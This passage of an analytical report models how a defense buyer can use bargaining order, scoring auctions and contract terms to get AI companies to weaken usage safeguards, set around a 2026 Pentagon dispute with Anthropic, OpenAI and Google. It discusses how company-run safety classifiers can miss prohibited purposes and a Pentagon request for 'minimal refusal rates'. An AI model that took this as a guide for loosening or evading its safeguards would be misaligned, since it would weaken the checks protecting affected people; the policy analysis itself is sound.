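A company's own cost of dropping doesn't affect this order, but only because Chan's principal can lower its payment to the second company. If the buyer can only add bonuses, the cost does affect the order. If dropping costs A 4, as before, and B 8, the buyer needs a bonus of just over 1 when it starts with A, and just over 5 when it starts with B. Starting with the more willing company is therefore cheaper, and a buyer would probably do that even without a strategy.

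The negotiation order that is cheapest for the buyer may not maximize total welfare. *Sequencing bilateral negotiations with externalities* finds that total welfare is highest when the principal bargains first with the agent with more bargaining power.

### When the companies cannot see each other's offers

Suppose the companies expect A to get the bonus, but neither can see the other's offer. The buyer can then offer A nothing. If A assumes that B's offer is unchanged, it still expects B to drop, and it drops too because −3 is better than −8. This saves the buyer 1.5, so it has no reason to pay the bonus that was supposed to start the process. B can work this out too, so the plan fails.

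*Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) proves for a wide range of cases that divide-and-conquer offers can't be part of an equilibrium if offers are private and agents have passive beliefs, meaning that an agent who gets a surprising offer assumes the others got the offers it expected. In Miklós-Thal and Shaffer's work on exclusive contracts, the strategy also fails with "wary" beliefs, where the agent assumes the other offers are the principal's best choices given the offer it received. The strategy can work if an agent who gets a surprising offer assumes everyone got the same one, but Miklós-Thal and Shaffer consider the beliefs this requires unrealistic.

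*Testing Passive versus Symmetric Beliefs in Contracting with Externalities* (Zhang, 2021) provides a statistical test of which beliefs people hold, but there are probably too few military AI contracts to apply it. The general conclusion has some experimental support. In the working-paper version of their study, Landeo and Spier (2008) found that secret offers reduced the seller's power to exclude a rival profitably.

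Keeping offers secret doesn't protect companies that already distrust each other. In the model of exclusive contracts, customers who expect the others to sign may still sign for free, whatever they believe about hidden offers. In Table C, a company will drop without a bonus if it thinks the chance that its rival will drop is more than 17 percent. But if the two companies trust each other, the buyer has to pay each of them a bonus of just over 1, because neither sees the other sign.

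Publicity about a first signing can therefore help the buyer, because a company that was guessing whether its rival would give in now knows that it has. The announcement also makes it harder for the buyer to go back on what it promised the first signer.

There are still good reasons to make military AI contracts public. Legislators and voters can't judge whether a safeguard survived unless they can read the terms. Companies need a way to check what the buyer tells them about their rivals. Staff and customers can object only to what they know about. Most of these benefits go to people outside the contract, who aren't counted in Segal's measure of welfare. The benefits seem more important than the few points a buyer might save on a bonus.

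The benefits of disclosure come from publishing the contract terms. Announcing only that a company has signed puts pressure on the companies that haven't and gives the public little to examine. Publishing unequal offers earlier wouldn't remove that pressure, since the buyer's strategy relies on the other companies knowing about the favored one. Requiring the buyer to offer every company the same terms would reduce it more.

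### Does the 2026 dispute fit?

Parts of the record look like divide and conquer: separate talks with several labs, a threatened penalty, Hegseth's hint that other vendors were more willing, and OpenAI's public announcement.

The timing fits the theory less well, because Anthropic had already refused, and Hegseth had announced the designation, before OpenAI announced its agreement. A buyer following the theory would have publicized the first signing and then given Anthropic time to respond. Michael's optimism on March 4 about a deal could mean that Anthropic had become more willing to sign after seeing OpenAI do so, or that the Pentagon was softening its terms.

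There is also no public evidence of a bonus, though a bonus wouldn't have to be money. If the limits stated in OpenAI's agreement raised the company's payoff from accepting "all lawful purposes" by 1.5, they would have the same effect as a payment. But OpenAI says it asked for every lab to get the same terms, which a first signer would have had little reason to do if it wanted to keep a special advantage.

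The simpler explanation is that the Pentagon needed a replacement for Claude and found a company that was ready to sell. This explains the agreement with OpenAI but not the penalty on Anthropic. The following evidence would help distinguish the two explanations.

| Evidence | Deliberate divide and conquer | Ordinary purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| Internal planning | Officials discuss whom to sign first and how the others will react | Officials discuss capability, price and delivery |
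| Draft contracts | The first signer gets concessions that the holdout was refused | Every company can have the same concessions |
| Later agreements | Terms get worse for similar companies that sign later | Terms follow price, quality and volume |
| Announcements | They come while other companies can still respond | They come when the agreement is ready |

Comparing OpenAI's full contract with the drafts that Michael and Amodei exchanged would probably be most useful. Unequal terms alone wouldn't settle the question, because companies differ in size and in what they sell. Continued pressure on other labs after OpenAI signed wouldn't settle it either, because the January memo had already made the demand general policy.

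## Compare award procedures: scoring, fixed requirements and contests

A buyer can have companies bid against one another instead of making them separate offers. The rules of the competition affect how much the winner weakens its safeguard, and in some competitions the losers weaken theirs too.

Hegseth's January memo made fast delivery of new models and "model objectivity" primary criteria for choosing suppliers, according to the passage quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. It also made the "any lawful use" term compulsory. A company can usually make up for a weak result on one criterion with a lower price or a stronger model, but not for refusing a compulsory term.

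### How a scoring auction works

Many US states ask contractors for large road projects to bid both a price and a number of days. The highway agency puts a dollar value on each day of disruption, adds the total cost of the days bid to the price, and picks the lowest sum. Asker and Cantillon's *Properties of scoring auctions* (2008) reports that 38 states were doing this by 2003 for projects where time was critical.

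In a scoring auction, the buyer publishes a scoring rule, a formula that combines price and other features of a bid into one score, and the bid with the best score wins. The economist Yeon-Koo Che published the standard analysis in 1993. In a first-score auction, the winner delivers exactly what it bid. In a second-score auction, the winner only has to match the runner-up's score, with any mix of price and quality. If the companies look alike to the buyer beforehand, the buyer does equally well on average under either version.

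Che showed that a bidder can choose its quality without considering its rivals, because competition affects only its price. Suppose a contractor could finish a day sooner for $8,000, and the agency values each day saved at $10,000. The contractor can finish a day sooner, raise its price by $9,000, and get both a better score and a higher profit. It should keep speeding up until saving another day would cost more than $10,000.

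This works because a dollar off the price always has the same effect on the score. *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* (2024) lists another rule in use, which ranks bids by price divided by quality. Under that rule, extra quality is worth more to a company that expects to win at a high price, so the company can no longer choose quality and price separately.

### Putting a price on a safeguard

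The same method can model a buyer that treats a safeguard as a defect. In the running example, companies could only choose Keep or Drop. Here a company can also weaken its safeguard to any strength s between 1 (the full safeguard) and 0 (none).

A full safeguard (s = 1) costs the buyer L, so a bid's score is −L × s − price. Weakening the safeguard costs a company k × (1 − s)² ÷ 2, so the first reductions cost little and later ones cost more. Company A cares more about its safeguard, so its k is 10, compared with 5 for B. Both companies spend the same on supplying the AI itself, so the model omits that cost.

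Each company weakens its safeguard until a further concession would cost it more than the score it gains. That point is s = 1 − L/k, or 0 if L is larger than k. With L = 4, the bids are:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard offered | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Cost of weakening it | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Best score without losing money | −3.2 | −2.4 |

B wins the second-score auction and has to match A's score of −3.2. Its remaining safeguard accounts for 0.8 of that, so B can charge 2.4 and earn a profit of 0.8.

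The winning safeguard has fallen from 1 to 0.2. Half of that fall occurs because the scoring rule makes every bidder weaken its safeguard, so even A would have delivered only 0.6. The other half occurs because the rule selects the company that values its safeguard least. If A became more committed and its k rose to 20, the buyer would still get a safeguard of 0.2 from B, and B's profit would rise to 1.2 because A would be less competitive. If B's k rose to 10, both companies would offer 0.6.

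Companies also differ in the quality of their models and the cost of running them. Asker and Cantillon prove that, under a rule like this one, the best score a company can offer without losing money is enough to predict how it will fare. They call this score the company's pseudotype, and they assume that companies' costs are statistically independent. Suppose A's model is worth 1 more to the buyer than B's. A's best score rises to −2.2, so it beats B and keeps its safeguard at 0.6. A large enough lead in capability can therefore let a company win while keeping a safeguard that the buyer dislikes.

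### Why a buyer might understate its dislike

The buyer can do better by announcing a smaller L than its real one. B's profit is L²/20, so it grows quickly with the weight that the rule puts on the safeguard. If the buyer announces L = 3 while its real loss is still 4, the result changes as follows:

| Announced L | B's safeguard | Price | B's profit | Buyer's real payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 | −3.2 |
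| 3 | 0.4 | 1.35 | 0.45 | −2.95 |

The announced rule gives B less credit for being flexible, so B has to compete harder on price. The buyer gets a stronger safeguard than it would like but saves more than enough money to make up for it. Che found that this holds generally when companies know their own costs and the buyer doesn't, because the best rule for the buyer then rewards quality less than the buyer values it. This buyer considers a weaker safeguard to be higher quality, so its best rule leaves more of the safeguard in place than it would prefer.

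But the announced rule works only if the companies believe it. If they expect officials to choose whichever bid they prefer, B only has to beat A on the officials' actual preferences, and the buyer is back at −3.2. Public buyers can often commit to a rule, because procurement law may bind them to their published criteria. The "other transaction" agreements that the Pentagon uses for AI are exempt from the usual procurement rules, so companies bidding for them have less reason to trust an announced weight.

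Officials often don't publish exact weights. Under US Army guidance in *1.3 Best Value Continuum*, a subjective tradeoff is appropriate for most of the Army's competitions. Suppliers then have to guess what the buyer wants. If A and B both guessed that L was 6 when it was 4, A would offer 0.4 and B would offer no safeguard. They could also guess too low, but a high guess is more likely if the buyer has publicly attacked a safeguard.

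The Pentagon negotiated with the labs separately, which may have cost it money. *Procurement when Price and Quality Matter* (Asker and Cantillon, 2006) compares simple procedures with the theoretical best for a buyer that doesn't know suppliers' fixed costs or their cost of adding quality. The baseline is an auction that scores bids by the buyer's real preferences. The best scoring auction captured, on average, more than two-thirds of the possible gain over that baseline. Approaching suppliers one at a time often did worse than the baseline. However, the model leaves out any effect of one company's contract on another, and divide-and-conquer offers depend on such effects.

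### What an absolute requirement costs

A buyer could instead accept only s = 0 and pick the lowest price. Removing the whole safeguard costs A 5 and B 2.5, so B wins at a price of 5 and earns 2.5, about three times its profit under scoring. The buyer's payoff is −5, compared with −3.2 under scoring, because removing the last 0.2 of B's safeguard is worth only 0.8 to the buyer but raises the price by 2.6.

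Asker and Cantillon prove more generally that, when suppliers look alike beforehand, a buyer always does better by scoring bids according to its real preferences than by setting minimum standards and choosing on price. The main problem in the example is the level of the buyer's requirement. If the buyer had accepted any safeguard of 0.6 or less, B would have won at a price of 0.8, and the buyer would have been at −3.2 again, with a much stronger safeguard still in place. But the buyer would have to know A's costs to choose that level.

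Even the figure of −5 holds only if A still bids. If A refuses to remove its safeguard at any price, B has no competitor and can charge whatever the buyer is willing to pay. The requirement also makes A's other strengths count for less. Under scoring, A could win if its model was worth more than 0.8 extra to the buyer, but with an absolute requirement it would need an advantage of more than 2.5.

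A buyer that insists on zero therefore needs another reason. There are several possibilities:

- The safeguard may do far more harm than L = 4 implies. The extra cost of an absolute requirement is (10 − L)²/20, which falls to 0.2 at L = 8. At L = 10 both companies would drop their safeguards under scoring anyway.
- Checking may be expensive. Any remaining limit, however weak, may require the buyer to train staff and review missions. Suppose the score includes a fixed charge for this. B drops the rest of its safeguard once the charge is above 0.1, and A does so once it is above 1.8. From then on, scoring and an absolute requirement give the same result, and the requirement is easier to run.
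- Commanders need to know who has the final say, which gets harder if each model comes with different limits.
- Accepting one limit may encourage other suppliers to ask for their own. If the buyer expects this to cost it more than 1.8 across later contracts, paying extra now is worthwhile.

A very large L is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's statement that it had no interest in either prohibited use, or with its acceptance of OpenAI's stated limits (unless those restrict it less than Anthropic's did). The best explanation seems to be that the department wanted to set a precedent that no supplier can overrule it on a lawful use. It may also have favored this requirement because compliance is easy to check. An official can see at once whether a contract contains "any lawful use" language, while the R Street Institute article quotes a criticism that 90 days was unrealistic for developing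 benchmarks of model objectivity.

### When companies pay before the award

In a scoring auction of this kind, only the winner bears the cost of weakening its safeguard. That fits a contract clause, because a losing company never has to sign it. But if the safeguard is a model's refusals and the buyer wants to test the finished system before choosing, every entrant has to retrain its model to remove them, and the losers don't get that money back.

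A company in this position discounts the reward by its chance of winning, so it offers s = 1 − (chance of winning) × L/k. If A and B each expect an even chance of winning, A offers 0.8 and B offers 0.6. The winner's safeguard is stronger than under ordinary scoring, but the loser has now weakened its safeguard too. If the loser sells the retrained model to other customers, they get the weaker safeguard even though the buyer never bought that model.

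Kovenock and Lu (2020), in *All Pay Quality-Bids in Score Procurement Auctions*, studied two suppliers with hidden costs and gave defense contracting as an example. When both suppliers pay their own costs upfront, quality and supplier profits tend to be lower than when the buyer reimburses the loser's costs, but the buyer tends to gain. The buyer may gain or lose from upfront payment relative to a procedure in which losing costs nothing.

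More bidders then mean smaller concessions from each. With four evenly matched labs, a company like A would offer 0.9 and one like B would offer 0.8. *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* (Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev, 2024) proves that, under the best procedure that treats all firms alike, quality similarly falls as the number of bidders rises, because each firm has a smaller chance of recovering its investment. More competition had the opposite effect with divide-and-conquer offers, where a third company made it cheaper to get everyone to drop. To predict the effect of more competition, an analyst therefore has to find out whether companies weaken their safeguards before or after the award.

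Andreyanov and colleagues also show that favoring one of several identical firms can be the buyer's best policy. If the firms have little private information about their costs, buying from a single supplier avoids duplicate investment. If the buyer's only tool is to limit how many firms can enter, it should usually admit either one or all of them. So an early choice of one supplier doesn't prove that the buyer meant to isolate the other firms.

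### Follow-on contracts as prizes

A prototype agreement may be worth less than the production work that can follow it. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020) examines whether a buyer should reward an innovator with cash or with the follow-on contract. Cash is better if the buyer knows every company's production costs, because the buyer can then give the production work to the company with the lowest costs.

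If the companies' costs are secret, whoever wins the production contract earns some profit from knowing its own costs. The buyer can use this profit as a reward by slightly favoring the innovator. A small bias rarely changes who wins, and when it does, the two companies' costs are close, so the buyer loses little. But it gives the innovator a noticeably stronger reason to work hard. Che and colleagues conclude that the buyer should favor the innovator in the follow-on competition if its idea is valuable and handicap it if the idea is poor. The buyer should add cash only for exceptionally valuable ideas and never split it among several innovators.

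They cite Congress's decision to let the Pentagon move from a prototype to production without a new competition as a real example of contracts used this way. Chile and South Korea use a milder form, giving companies that propose projects extra points when they bid on them.

For a company deciding whether to drop a safeguard, the prize therefore includes the chance of later work. In the running example, if the buyer reserves a contract for companies that drop the safeguard, dropping it is the dominant choice when the contract is worth more than 12. A contract worth 10 is too small on its own. If it also brings a 10 percent chance of another contract worth 30, its expected value is 13, and both companies drop the safeguard even without a penalty. An analyst who looked only at the $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's agreement could miss much of the incentive.

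The effect also depends on how the buyer judges a prototype. If officials rate a prototype higher when its supplier sets no limits on its use, a company that keeps its safeguard during the prototype stage enters the production competition at a disadvantage or never reaches it.

### Research contests and handicaps

Sometimes the buyer can't write a contract on quality because no court could verify it. *Optimal Design of Research Contests* (Che and Gale, 2003) studies this case for buyers that also can't charge entry fees. In the best contest in a large class, the buyer invites just two suppliers, lets them do the research, and then has each name the prize it wants. If one supplier is more efficient, the buyer should handicap that supplier. Otherwise the weaker one may give up, leaving the stronger one with little reason to try hard or ask for a smaller prize.

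A handicap would also have helped the buyer in the scoring example. If the buyer subtracted 0.7 from B's score, B would still win but would have to cut its price from 2.4 to 1.7. A buyer that wanted unrestricted AI as cheaply as possible would therefore keep the reluctant company in the competition and handicap the willing one. By excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon gave up this pressure on the remaining companies. That is further evidence that it wanted something besides a good price, although several other labs were still competing.

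A buyer may also want suppliers with different strengths, such as one model for fast operations and another for work where errors have serious consequences. Protopappas and Rietzke (2025), in *Incentivizing variety in innovation contests with specialized suppliers*, find that a fixed prize can produce the ideal variety if the suppliers are evenly matched and their specialties are far enough apart. If one supplier has an inherent advantage, the buyer needs an auction instead.

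### Scoring safeguards positively

A buyer that wants stronger safeguards can use the same procedures with the sign reversed. The US Army describes a suitable format in *B-2 Value Adjusted Total Evaluated Price Tradeoff*. Bids must meet every minimum requirement, and the buyer publishes a dollar credit for performance above those minimums. In one example, a trailer must carry at least 80,000 pounds, and each extra 50 pounds earns a credit of $1,000, up to $100,000.

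| Bid | Price | Payload (pounds) | Price after credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,050,000 | 83,500 | $980,000 |
| B | $1,000,000 | 80,000 | $1,000,000 |
| C | $1,150,000 | 85,000 | $1,050,000 |
| D | $950,000 | 85,000 | Rejected: fails two other minimums |

Bid A has the lowest price after the credit, though the Army would still pay its full price. Bid D has the lowest price before the credit and the highest payload but is excluded, as a company with an excellent model would be if it refused a compulsory clause. The Marine Corps bought its Enhanced Combat Helmet with this method, according to a presentation by the Army Contracting Command (2017). For AI, the credit could go to companies that pass tests harder than the required minimum or let outside evaluators examine their models.

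*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar scheme for a regulator. Companies submit models, and the regulator bars any that fall below a safety threshold. It then pairs the rest at random and gives a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval, to the safer model in each pair. With a threshold alone, companies have no reason to exceed it. In the paper's tests, the bonus raised compliance by 20 percent and participation by 15 percent over simpler rules. Every entrant pays for its safety work whether or not it wins the bonus, and the public benefits because the losers' safer models are also released. The scheme assumes that the regulator can measure safety as a single number and that higher spending reliably raises it. Both assumptions are optimistic for advanced AI, and a buyer that can't observe quality well will have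 trouble rewarding it.

A credit for testing can even protect a limit on use. Testing at level t costs 5t²/2 for A and twice that for B. If the earlier buyer with L = 4 adds a credit of 5 for full testing, with partial credit for less, A tests fully and B tests half as much.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Best score from the limit on use | −3.2 | −2.4 |
| Credit for testing, minus its cost | 2.5 | 1.25 |
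| Total | −0.7 | −1.15 |

A now wins and keeps its limit on use at 0.6, although the buyer dislikes that limit as much as before. This happens only because A, the company with the stronger limit, can also test more cheaply. If B were the cheaper tester, the credit would widen B's lead. An absolute requirement that both companies remove their limits would also undo the effect. A's total would then be −2.5 and B's −1.25, so B would win with half the testing.

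## Check what the contract can and cannot enforce

The payoff tables assume that everyone can see whether a company kept its safeguard, and that a kept safeguard works. A signed contract guarantees neither. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and says it kept its red lines. Google's agreement reportedly includes similar limits but gives the company no veto. To place such companies in the tables, an analyst has to ask, for each clause, what would happen if the buyer did what the clause forbids.

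Enforcement can fail for two basic reasons. The contract may be incomplete, meaning it doesn't settle the case that comes up, or the breach may be a hidden action, something one party does that the other can't see. Economists have studied both problems in ordinary purchasing.

### Rewarding what is easy to count

Contracts for home remodeling rarely pay the builder extra for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why. The builder has limited attention, so a bonus for speed, which the owner can measure, draws attention away from careful work, which the owner can't measure. If a careless job is worth nothing to the owner, the best contract pays a flat fee. Commercial construction contracts often do reward speed, because commercial buyers can specify quality and check it.

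It is easy to count how often a military AI system refuses requests, but deciding whether each refusal was right takes judgment. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* on a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says it rejected that wording.

The Pentagon had an understandable reason to ask. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 breaks a limit, and that a filter blocks 90 percent of those but also 1 percent of lawful requests. Out of a million requests, the filter blocks 90 prohibited ones and about 10,000 lawful ones, so an officer whose request is refused will nearly always be right to think the refusal was a mistake. But the easiest way for a supplier to lower the refusal rate is to loosen the filter, which also lets more prohibited requests through.

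The buyer could instead test the filter on requests that both sides have labeled in advance, and count both kinds of error. If it can't, Holmstrom and Milgrom favor weakening the reward for the measurable task or directly restricting what the supplier may do. They also find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. For AI, that suggests that people whose pay depends on reducing refusals should not judge the safeguards.

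### Harm that breaks no clause

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, study contractors who run services such as prisons. The contract describes a basic service but can't anticipate every way of changing it. Suppose a contractor spends $100,000 working out how to operate with cheaper guards, which saves $150,000 but lowers the value of the prison's service by $80,000. The contractor gains $50,000 without breaking the contract, while society as a whole loses $30,000.

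The same contractor may pass up a worthwhile improvement. Suppose an idea would cost $100,000 to develop and be worth $150,000. The contractor needs the government's agreement to get paid for it, and if they split the $150,000 equally, the contractor receives only $75,000. A government employee running the prison would need approval for the cheaper guards too, so the government would consider the harm before deciding, but the employee would have even less reason to develop improvements.

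These results depend on residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. When a contract limits military uses of AI, the buyer may be the one that exploits the gaps. An official can find a use that the supplier didn't foresee but would have prohibited, and the supplier bears some of the consequences.

In Hart and colleagues' model, both sides know that quality has fallen but can't prove it to a court. An AI company's engineers could be in the same position if they saw a questionable use on a classified network.

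### When plans have to change

Construction contracts usually either set a fixed price or reimburse the builder's costs and add a fee (cost-plus). Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, show that cost-plus suits more complex projects. A fixed price gives the builder a reason to save money, but every change to the plan requires renegotiation. Under cost-plus, the builder has less reason to save money but can adapt easily.

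A fixed price is better when its cost saving exceeds the chance of a change multiplied by the extra loss from renegotiating. If it saves 5 and renegotiating would lose an extra 20, the chance of a change has to be below 25 percent. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimates that adapting contracts costs 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid even on highway paving, which is simple compared with AI.

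A strict limit on use resembles a fixed-price contract, because any exception requires a negotiation. "All lawful purposes" is closer to a cost-plus contract, because the buyer can adapt without asking. Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of release, so unforeseen uses are likely, which supports the Pentagon's case for flexibility. But a cost-plus builder is paid for each change, whereas an AI company gets nothing when the buyer finds a new lawful use that the company objects to.

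Complexity also gives the Pentagon a reason to negotiate with the labs instead of holding an auction, even if it pays more, because talking before signing lets it use what the labs know. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003) found in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* that private buyers in Northern California were more likely to negotiate contracts for complicated buildings, and tended to choose larger, more experienced builders for them.

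Many building contracts also cover what happens when the two sides can't agree on a change. The owner's architect can order the work to go ahead and propose how to adjust the price. The published parts of OpenAI's agreement give nobody a similar role. The Pentagon planned a working group with AI labs and cloud providers, but OpenAI describes it as a forum for dialogue.

### OpenAI's terms, clause by clause

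OpenAI published excerpts from its agreement when it defended the deal in late February. Most of the limits are defined by other rules. For example, the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." This clause doesn't require human control of a weapon unless another rule does. The limit on domestic law enforcement has an exception for uses permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act (which restricts the military's role in policing) and other laws. Tillipman argues that limits of this kind leave interpretation to the Pentagon and make enforcement depend on authorities the government controls.

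OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today," so the Pentagon couldn't widen the permitted uses by rewriting its own policy. That would be a real concession by the buyer, but the published excerpts only partly support OpenAI's claim. They date one weapons directive to January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but elsewhere refer to "applicable" laws and directives without specifying a version. The full contract may be clearer. Even if it does fix the text of the rules, officials could later interpret that text differently.

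The March amendment on surveillance begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and says that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Tillipman raises a problem with each phrase:

- The opening words could simply reinforce the ban, or they could limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman thinks the structure of the agreement favors the narrower reading.
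- "Intentionally" may leave out surveillance that is a by-product of another task. Suppose an analyst asks the system to map a foreign suspect's contacts, and the result includes profiles of 40 Americans. The Pentagon could say that it never intended to monitor them.

The amendment's next sentence helps OpenAI on the first point, because it applies the limit to deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. The government can often buy such data legally, so much of that sentence would have no effect if the ban covered only illegal surveillance. This gap in the law worried Anthropic, and on paper OpenAI got a limit that addresses it. The word "deliberate" still leaves the by-product problem unsolved.

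OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, won't use the system without a new agreement. This limit is easier to check because it depends on who uses the system, not on why. But it wouldn't stop another office from running a similar search.

### Remedies that come after the use

In practice, a Pentagon official decides that a use is lawful and goes ahead. The company may find out later and object. Under ordinary federal contracts, according to Tillipman, it usually has to keep performing while it pursues a claim, and the remedy is usually money. That does little for people whom the government has already watched or targeted, and they aren't parties to the contract. (Whether they can sue is a question of liability law.)

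The law that sets up this claims process doesn't cover "other transaction" agreements, so a company with such an agreement has only the procedures it negotiated. If the model reaches the military in another firm's product, the developer's rights may also depend on its separate contract with that firm.

OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke it. Termination would end every use of the system, including those nobody objects to, and couldn't undo what had already happened. A company may also hesitate to end a large contract over one disputed use, so the buyer could expect small breaches to go unpunished.

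### Controls that the company runs

OpenAI's main defense is that it doesn't rely on contract language alone. It runs the models in the cloud with its own "safety stack," which includes classifiers that check for prohibited uses. OpenAI can update these classifiers itself, and its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are involved in the work. It says other labs weakened their built-in safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies.

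The comparison with Anthropic is partly valid. Anthropic says it couldn't see its deployed models, so it would have had trouble detecting a breach of its contract limits. But a clear written ban can have an effect even without monitoring, because it gives officials and their lawyers a reason to stop. The Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic's limits, which suggests it thought they had some effect.

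However, a classifier can check only requests and answers, not the purpose behind them. A request to sort a set of location records might look the same whether the people in them are foreign soldiers or American protesters. OpenAI also argues that cloud-only access rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model running on the device itself. This restriction makes some weapons harder to build, but a model on a network can still help choose targets. Claude was reportedly proposing targets for the Iran campaign through Palantir's system on classified networks.

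Tillipman also notes that the published terms leave unclear whether the company's control over the safety stack or the buyer's right to all lawful uses prevails when the stack blocks a lawful request. OpenAI can cite its "full discretion" over the stack, while the Pentagon can cite "all lawful purposes" and the January memo's demand for models without usage constraints. A draft rule for civilian agencies would settle this in the government's favor by prohibiting AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies.

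Sam Altman seemed to expect bargaining to decide the matter. He told staff that he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them." He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. If he is right, the filter's protection depends partly on how far ahead OpenAI's models are.

The Pentagon's acceptance of this design is hard to reconcile with its complaint about Anthropic. Tillipman says the government accepted OpenAI's approach because it removes the risk that a supplier will disable the system during an operation. But a company that runs a cloud service and updates its filters has more power to interrupt an operation than one that can't reach its deployed model. The Pentagon may have cared more about who has the final say than about who has technical control, or the full contract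 may limit OpenAI's discretion.

### Dependence on both sides

A buyer that has built a supplier's model into its operations has good reason to fear being cut off, because officers would have to retrain and other software might stop working. Adding suppliers reduces that risk. Discussing the Google deal, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority, according to Tom's Hardware.

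The supplier becomes dependent too. Suppose both companies in the running example sign with their limits, and each gets half of the contract, or 5. The buyer then ignores company A's limit, and A loses as much as if it had dropped the limit itself (c + h = 6). If A withdraws at once, it avoids losing the 6 but gives up the 5, so it is better off by 1. A penalty for withdrawing of more than 1 would therefore make it stay. Even without a penalty, A would stay if it discovered the breach when more than 1 of the 6 could no longer be recovered and the 5 was still to come.

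If A were the only supplier, it would have the whole contract, worth 10, and would stay even if it discovered the breach immediately. Losing a sole supplier would hurt the buyer most, but that supplier would also give up the most revenue by leaving. The administration reportedly planned to keep Claude even if Anthropic withdrew it, so a supplier willing to lose the money might still be unable to leave.

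### A checklist for each safeguard

An analyst can ask the same five questions about every protection in an agreement. These are tentative answers for the ones that OpenAI describes.

| Protection | Who interprets it first? | Who can observe a breach? | Who can stop the use? | How fast? | At what cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written limit | The buyer | Mostly the buyer | The buyer, or a court if one has the power | Possibly months or years | A legal dispute |
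| Company-run filter | The company | The company, if the request reveals it | The company | Immediately | Blocked lawful requests |
| Cleared company staff | The staff | The staff, for work they can see | Unclear; they can at least raise concerns | Perhaps hours or days | A strained working relationship |
| Termination | The company | Whoever discovers the breach | The company, unless the government keeps the system | After the use | Lost revenue and perhaps a penalty |

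Outsiders have trouble answering even the first question. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of its contract. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the surveillance amendment when it became public. In September, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described more than 400 pages of contract papers from four AI companies, many of them heavily redacted.

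The "minimal refusal rates" clause came from this release. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents were labeled as drafts. OpenAI and the Pentagon had both signed a paper on February 6 indicating that OpenAI accepted an amendment with the same number. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but hours later told The Intercept to disregard that. OpenAI says the document was an early draft. The clause is therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but not of what OpenAI agreed to.

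### Keep or Drop in name only

Google's April agreement may be a Keep on paper but have the effect of a Drop. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that, under the agreement, nobody should use the system for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control." On one reading, this wording allows even mass surveillance if a human supervises it. The agreement also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

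Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) adds that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept control of its own. If these reports are accurate, the buyer interprets Google's limits and can also ask for changes to the technical controls that might enforce them. Google kept more control over its part in another project, a Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms, by withdrawing after an internal ethics review.

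Weak clauses can suit both parties. One downside of dropping a safeguard is that a company's staff object. They object less if they mistake a weak limit for a strong one, and the buyer gives up little by agreeing to it. Staff don't always make this mistake. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly criticized Google's limits as aspirational language without legal force.

OpenAI's agreement may be the reverse, a Drop that works partly like a Keep because its remaining controls still stop some unwanted uses. Let e be the share of those uses they stop, and suppose the costs of dropping fall in proportion. Dropping then costs a company 6 × (1 − e) instead of 6. In Table B, where the buyer reserves the contract for companies that drop, the gain from dropping is 5. Keep was the dominant choice there when dropping cost 6, but Drop becomes dominant once e is above 1/6.

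If e is 1/2, both companies in Table B drop their full safeguards and get 1 each. Without the option of partial control, they would have kept those safeguards and got 5 each. In Table D they would have dropped them anyway, so the same control raises each company's payoff from −3 to 1 and stops half of the unwanted uses. OpenAI's design therefore looks much better if the Pentagon would otherwise have obtained an unrestricted model, as Altman expected, than if a joint refusal could have preserved the original limits. Nobody outside the agreement can estimate e yet. The most useful evidence would be how many requests OpenAI's filters have blocked and how often the Pentagon got OpenAI to unblock them.

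## Size the incentives from defense purchasing records

In the running example, the contract is worth 10 and the penalty is 6, but nobody measured either number. Economists have used Pentagon records to estimate how strongly aircraft makers, missile companies and small research firms respond to what a defense buyer rewards. None of these studies measured safeguards that companies dropped at the buyer's request, but their results can help an analyst judge how large a prize is, what companies will spend to win it, and whether to expect an AI company to respond the same way.

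### What companies spend to win

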